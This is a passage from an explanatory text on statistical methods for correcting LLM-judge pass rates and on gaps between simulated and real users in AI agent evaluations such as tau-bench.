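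The judge made 2.36 false fails for every false pass, so it was too strict overall. These results may still overstate how well it judges. Sonnet 4.5 judged conversations it had written, which gave models an advantage in RankJudge. Mussabayev and colleagues also describe refining the judge on such conversations, and testing it on the same ones would inflate the results.

### Correcting a pass rate

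If the evaluator knows how often the judge errs, simple algebra can correct the pass rate. The correction uses the two shares that balanced accuracy averages: sensitivity (good replies accepted) and specificity (bad replies rejected). In these terms, the measured pass rate from Collot and colleagues' argument is

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

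observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With an observed rate of 70%, a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, the estimate is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.75, or 67%. As a check, if 667 of 1,000 conversations are good, the judge accepts 633 of them and 67 of the 333 bad ones, for a total of 700, which matches the observed 70%.

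Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. The paper also shows that the same judge can overrate weak assistants and underrate strong ones. In the example, the judge's average score matches the true rate only when that rate is 80%. An assistant with a true rate of 40% scores 50% on average, and one with a true rate of 95% scores 91%.

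### Why the interval gets wider

The evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of labels. Let *p* be the observed rate on *n* conversations, *x* the corrected rate, *S* the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ good conversations, and *C* the specificity measured on *m*₀ bad ones. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *x*)² *C*(1 − *C*)/*m*₀ + *x*² *S*(1 − *S*)/*m*₁] / (*S* + *C* − 1)²

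Only the first term shrinks when the judge grades more conversations. The denominator also makes every error larger, and a worse judge increases this effect. The 95% intervals below are for the example and assume that people labeled another 200 conversations and found 133 good and 67 bad.

| Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Raw judge score on 1,000 conversations | ±2.8 points, around the wrong value |
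| Corrected, if the error rates were known exactly | ±3.8 points |
| Corrected, with error rates from the 200 labels | ±6.6 points |
| The 200 human labels alone, without a judge | ±6.5 points |

In this example the judge's 1,000 verdicts add nothing, because the pass rate among the 200 labeled conversations is just as good an estimate. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction does better than human labels alone. They also suggest starting with a small pilot, then labeling more of whichever kind of conversation, good or bad, adds more uncertainty.

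A shortage of labeled bad replies often limits how precisely a judge can be validated. If only 10% of replies are bad, a random sample of 200 labeled replies will include only about 20 bad ones. A judge that rejects 16 of those has a measured specificity of 80%, but its true specificity could easily be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

### When the judge treats two assistants differently

Labeling is expensive, so an evaluator may want to measure the judge's error rates once and use them for every assistant. This works only if the judge has the same error rates on all of them. Suppose two assistants both have a true rate of 67%, but the second has a confident tone that lowers the judge's specificity from 80% to 60%. The judge gives them 70% and 77%. Correcting both with the first assistant's error rates gives 67% and 76%, which widens a false difference from 7 points to 9.

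Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered single exam questions rather than holding conversations, and two judges graded the answers. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in biology, in percentage points.

| | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
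| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |

Gemma was better than Qwen, but the raw scores put it well behind, and correcting both assistants' scores with the same error rates put it further behind, with apparent confidence. As a judge, Mistral Large accepted Qwen's right answers 38 points more often than Qwen's wrong ones, but the difference for Gemma was only 9 points. Using separate error rates for each assistant removed the false confidence, but the interval for Mistral Large then ran from −63.5 to +52.8, too wide to be useful. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each assistant and making a weaker claim when those rates differ or the judge is poor.

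SIT-Eval seems to have a similar problem. If half of its 3,145 verdicts should have been passes, the judge accepted only about 78% of good replies. A flawless tutor would then score about 78%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% as a tutor, which the formula would correct to an impossible 106%. Evidently, either the judge's error rates on the replies written to order don't apply to real tutors, or the mix of rules was different.

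### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a few human labels with many judge verdicts and doesn't need the two error rates. People label a random sample of one assistant's conversations, and the judge grades both that sample and a much larger set. The simplest version is

estimate = judge's average on the large set + (human average − judge's average on the labeled set)

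Suppose the judge passes 70% of the 1,000 conversations. On the 200 labeled ones, people pass 66% and the judge passes 71%. The judge's pass rate is 5 points too high on the labeled conversations, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 is 65%.

A refined version, PPI++, decides how much to rely on the judge:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the labeled set)

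The method chooses the weight λ that minimizes the variance. Setting λ = 1 gives the simple version, and at λ = 0 the method does not use the judge. A useless judge therefore gets almost no weight, whereas with such a judge the error-rate correction divides by a number close to zero. For the example judge, the best λ is about 0.66 and the margin of error is ±4.6 points. People would have to label about 400 conversations to match that margin without a judge.

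Prediction-powered inference also works for scores on a scale, but every assistant needs its own labels. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most versions used in AI evaluation also assume that the choice of what to label doesn't depend on earlier results, so an evaluator can't label only the conversations that look suspicious. Lee and colleagues write that the method becomes biased if the labeled set has a different mix of good and bad replies from the large set. The error-rate correction tolerates a different mix, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

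PPI++ also does not make up for a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology test, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 and 13.7 points, about three times the true difference.

Judge scores need correcting even when they agree closely with people's scores. Arawjo found that statistical tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives, meaning differences that look real but aren't. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Arawjo's software reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels. As a rule of thumb, a judge is worth using if the square of the correlation between its scores and people's is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The judge in the example reaches about 0.6.

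### Learning a correction from experts

The corrections so far adjust an average, but an evaluator can also learn how to adjust each score. *MELISSA*, a method for grading long conversations in parts, uses human ratings to learn how a judge's scores tend to err, without retraining the judge. On 100 technical interviews conducted by AI and rated by experts, this correction alone cut the judge's error by more than half. GPT-4o-mini with the correction did better than the larger Claude 3.5 without it, though this reflects the correction more than the difference between the two models. Having a model audit the scores afterward often made good scores worse.

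The MELISSA researchers conclude that judges can mostly tell good interviews from bad ones but have trouble using the scale. A large gain from a simple adjustment is consistent with that conclusion, but it may not hold elsewhere. In the spoken conversations that Züfle and colleagues studied, rescaling brought the judges' scores closer together, but most judges still couldn't pick the better conversation.

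*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) also learned corrections from a small number of human labels, and the corrected judgments were better than the raw ones on every dataset and measure tested. Adding examples of human ratings to the judge's prompt worked poorly by comparison. A learned correction needs to be tested on held-out conversations, just as a prompt does, because both can overfit the conversations used to develop them.

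### Ten turns are not ten observations

The formulas above treat each verdict as independent evidence. This is reasonable for whole conversations about different tasks, but not for turns of the same conversation, which share a user, a task and a history. If an assistant misunderstands the order number in turn 2, it may fail turns 3 to 10 for the same reason.

Suppose a judge grades 100 conversations of ten turns each and passes 70% of the 1,000 replies. Treating the replies as independent gives a margin of error of ±2.8 points. If verdicts within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is larger by a factor of

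1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7

The 1,000 replies then give only about as much information as 270 independent ones, and the margin of error is ±5.5 points. If every conversation passed or failed as a whole, they would give as much information as 100, and the margin would be ±9 points. An evaluator who treats the replies as independent will report many differences between assistants that are due only to chance. Adding conversations reduces the margin more than adding turns to existing ones.

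A cluster bootstrap handles the problem without a formula:

1. Draw 100 conversations at random from the 100, allowing repeats, and keep all the turns of each.
2. Redraw the human-labeled conversations in the same way and recalculate the judge's error rates.
3. Correct the new pass rate with the new error rates.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

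*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a similar procedure to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. A model had classified 65,704 pairs of points, but the pairs came from only 82 papers, so the researchers resampled whole papers 10,000 times.

Repeated attempts at one task should also stay together when the evaluator resamples. When two assistants face the same tasks, their results on each task should stay together too.

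### Errors from the simulated user

All these methods estimate how people would judge the conversations that took place. If the user was simulated, real customers might have had different conversations, and no grader can correct for that. For example, a simulated customer may open the tahini refund conversation with a full name, email address and order number, while a real one writes "hi, need to return something". The test then leaves out the second conversation, which is harder for the assistant.

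In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, and 31 simulated users then played the same role. The assistant, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the user, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. The simulated users gave more information at once and complained less about mistakes. When GPT-4o played the user, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's.

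The assistant succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate users than it did with people, but the researchers think this is because those models followed the task instructions poorly. In a small test on 50 tasks, telling GPT-5 mini to behave more like the human participants made some of its habits more human, but moved the assistant's success rates further from those with people.

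The participants' opinions would not have been a good standard for task success. They judged the task successful in 71% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's check and in about 67% of those that passed. Earlier audits found that some of the checks are wrong, but customers also can't see the database.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as the assistant on τ-bench's retail tasks. Changing only the model that simulated the user, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, raised GPT-4o's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. The researchers also compared simulated users with people on 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. GPT-4o had succeeded on these tasks half the time with a simulated user, and it succeeded 45.2% of the time with participants in the United States.

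These averages are close, but the differences are larger within groups of tasks. The assistant succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where all five simulated runs had failed, and with only 39.0% on tasks with 60% success in simulation. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since the researchers sorted the tasks by those same five runs, and a sixth might have gone differently.

The success rate was also lower for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than for white speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), and the gap widened to 19 percentage points among users aged 55 or over. Tests with a single simulated user can't detect such differences.

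The causes of failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real users. They blamed the assistant alone for 49% of the failures with simulated users, but only about 24% of those with real users. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would underestimate how often real users misunderstand or leave something out.

Making the simulated user sound more human doesn't necessarily fix the scores. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared several methods with 483 of the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study, in which GPT-5.2 had succeeded 61% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each method's success rate was from 61%. PPol and RealUserSim give the simulated user a persona designed to be realistic. CUE, the researchers' own method, derives a persona from a real user's conversation.

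| Method | Llama 3.1 8B as user | GPT-5.4 Mini as user | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 21 | 9 | 21 |
| PPol | 45 | 22 | 34 |
| RealUserSim | 43 | 11 | 32 |
| CUE | 35 | 9 | 12 |

PPol scored highest on one measure of natural behavior, but the success rate with PPol was further from the human rate than the success rate with no persona. CUE gave a clear improvement only with Gemini.

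Scores can agree across simulated users and still not hold for real ones. Mohamed and colleagues tried three models as the patient on 100 cases, and GPT-4o's diagnostic accuracy stayed between 29% and 31%. The choice among those three models hardly affected the score, but all three followed the same instructions and answered from the same written record. Real patients might behave differently from all of them.

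In each of these τ-bench studies, people talked to only one assistant. The studies therefore show that simulated users can produce the wrong success rate, but not how often simulated users rank assistants incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing assistants broadly with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the ranking stays the same.
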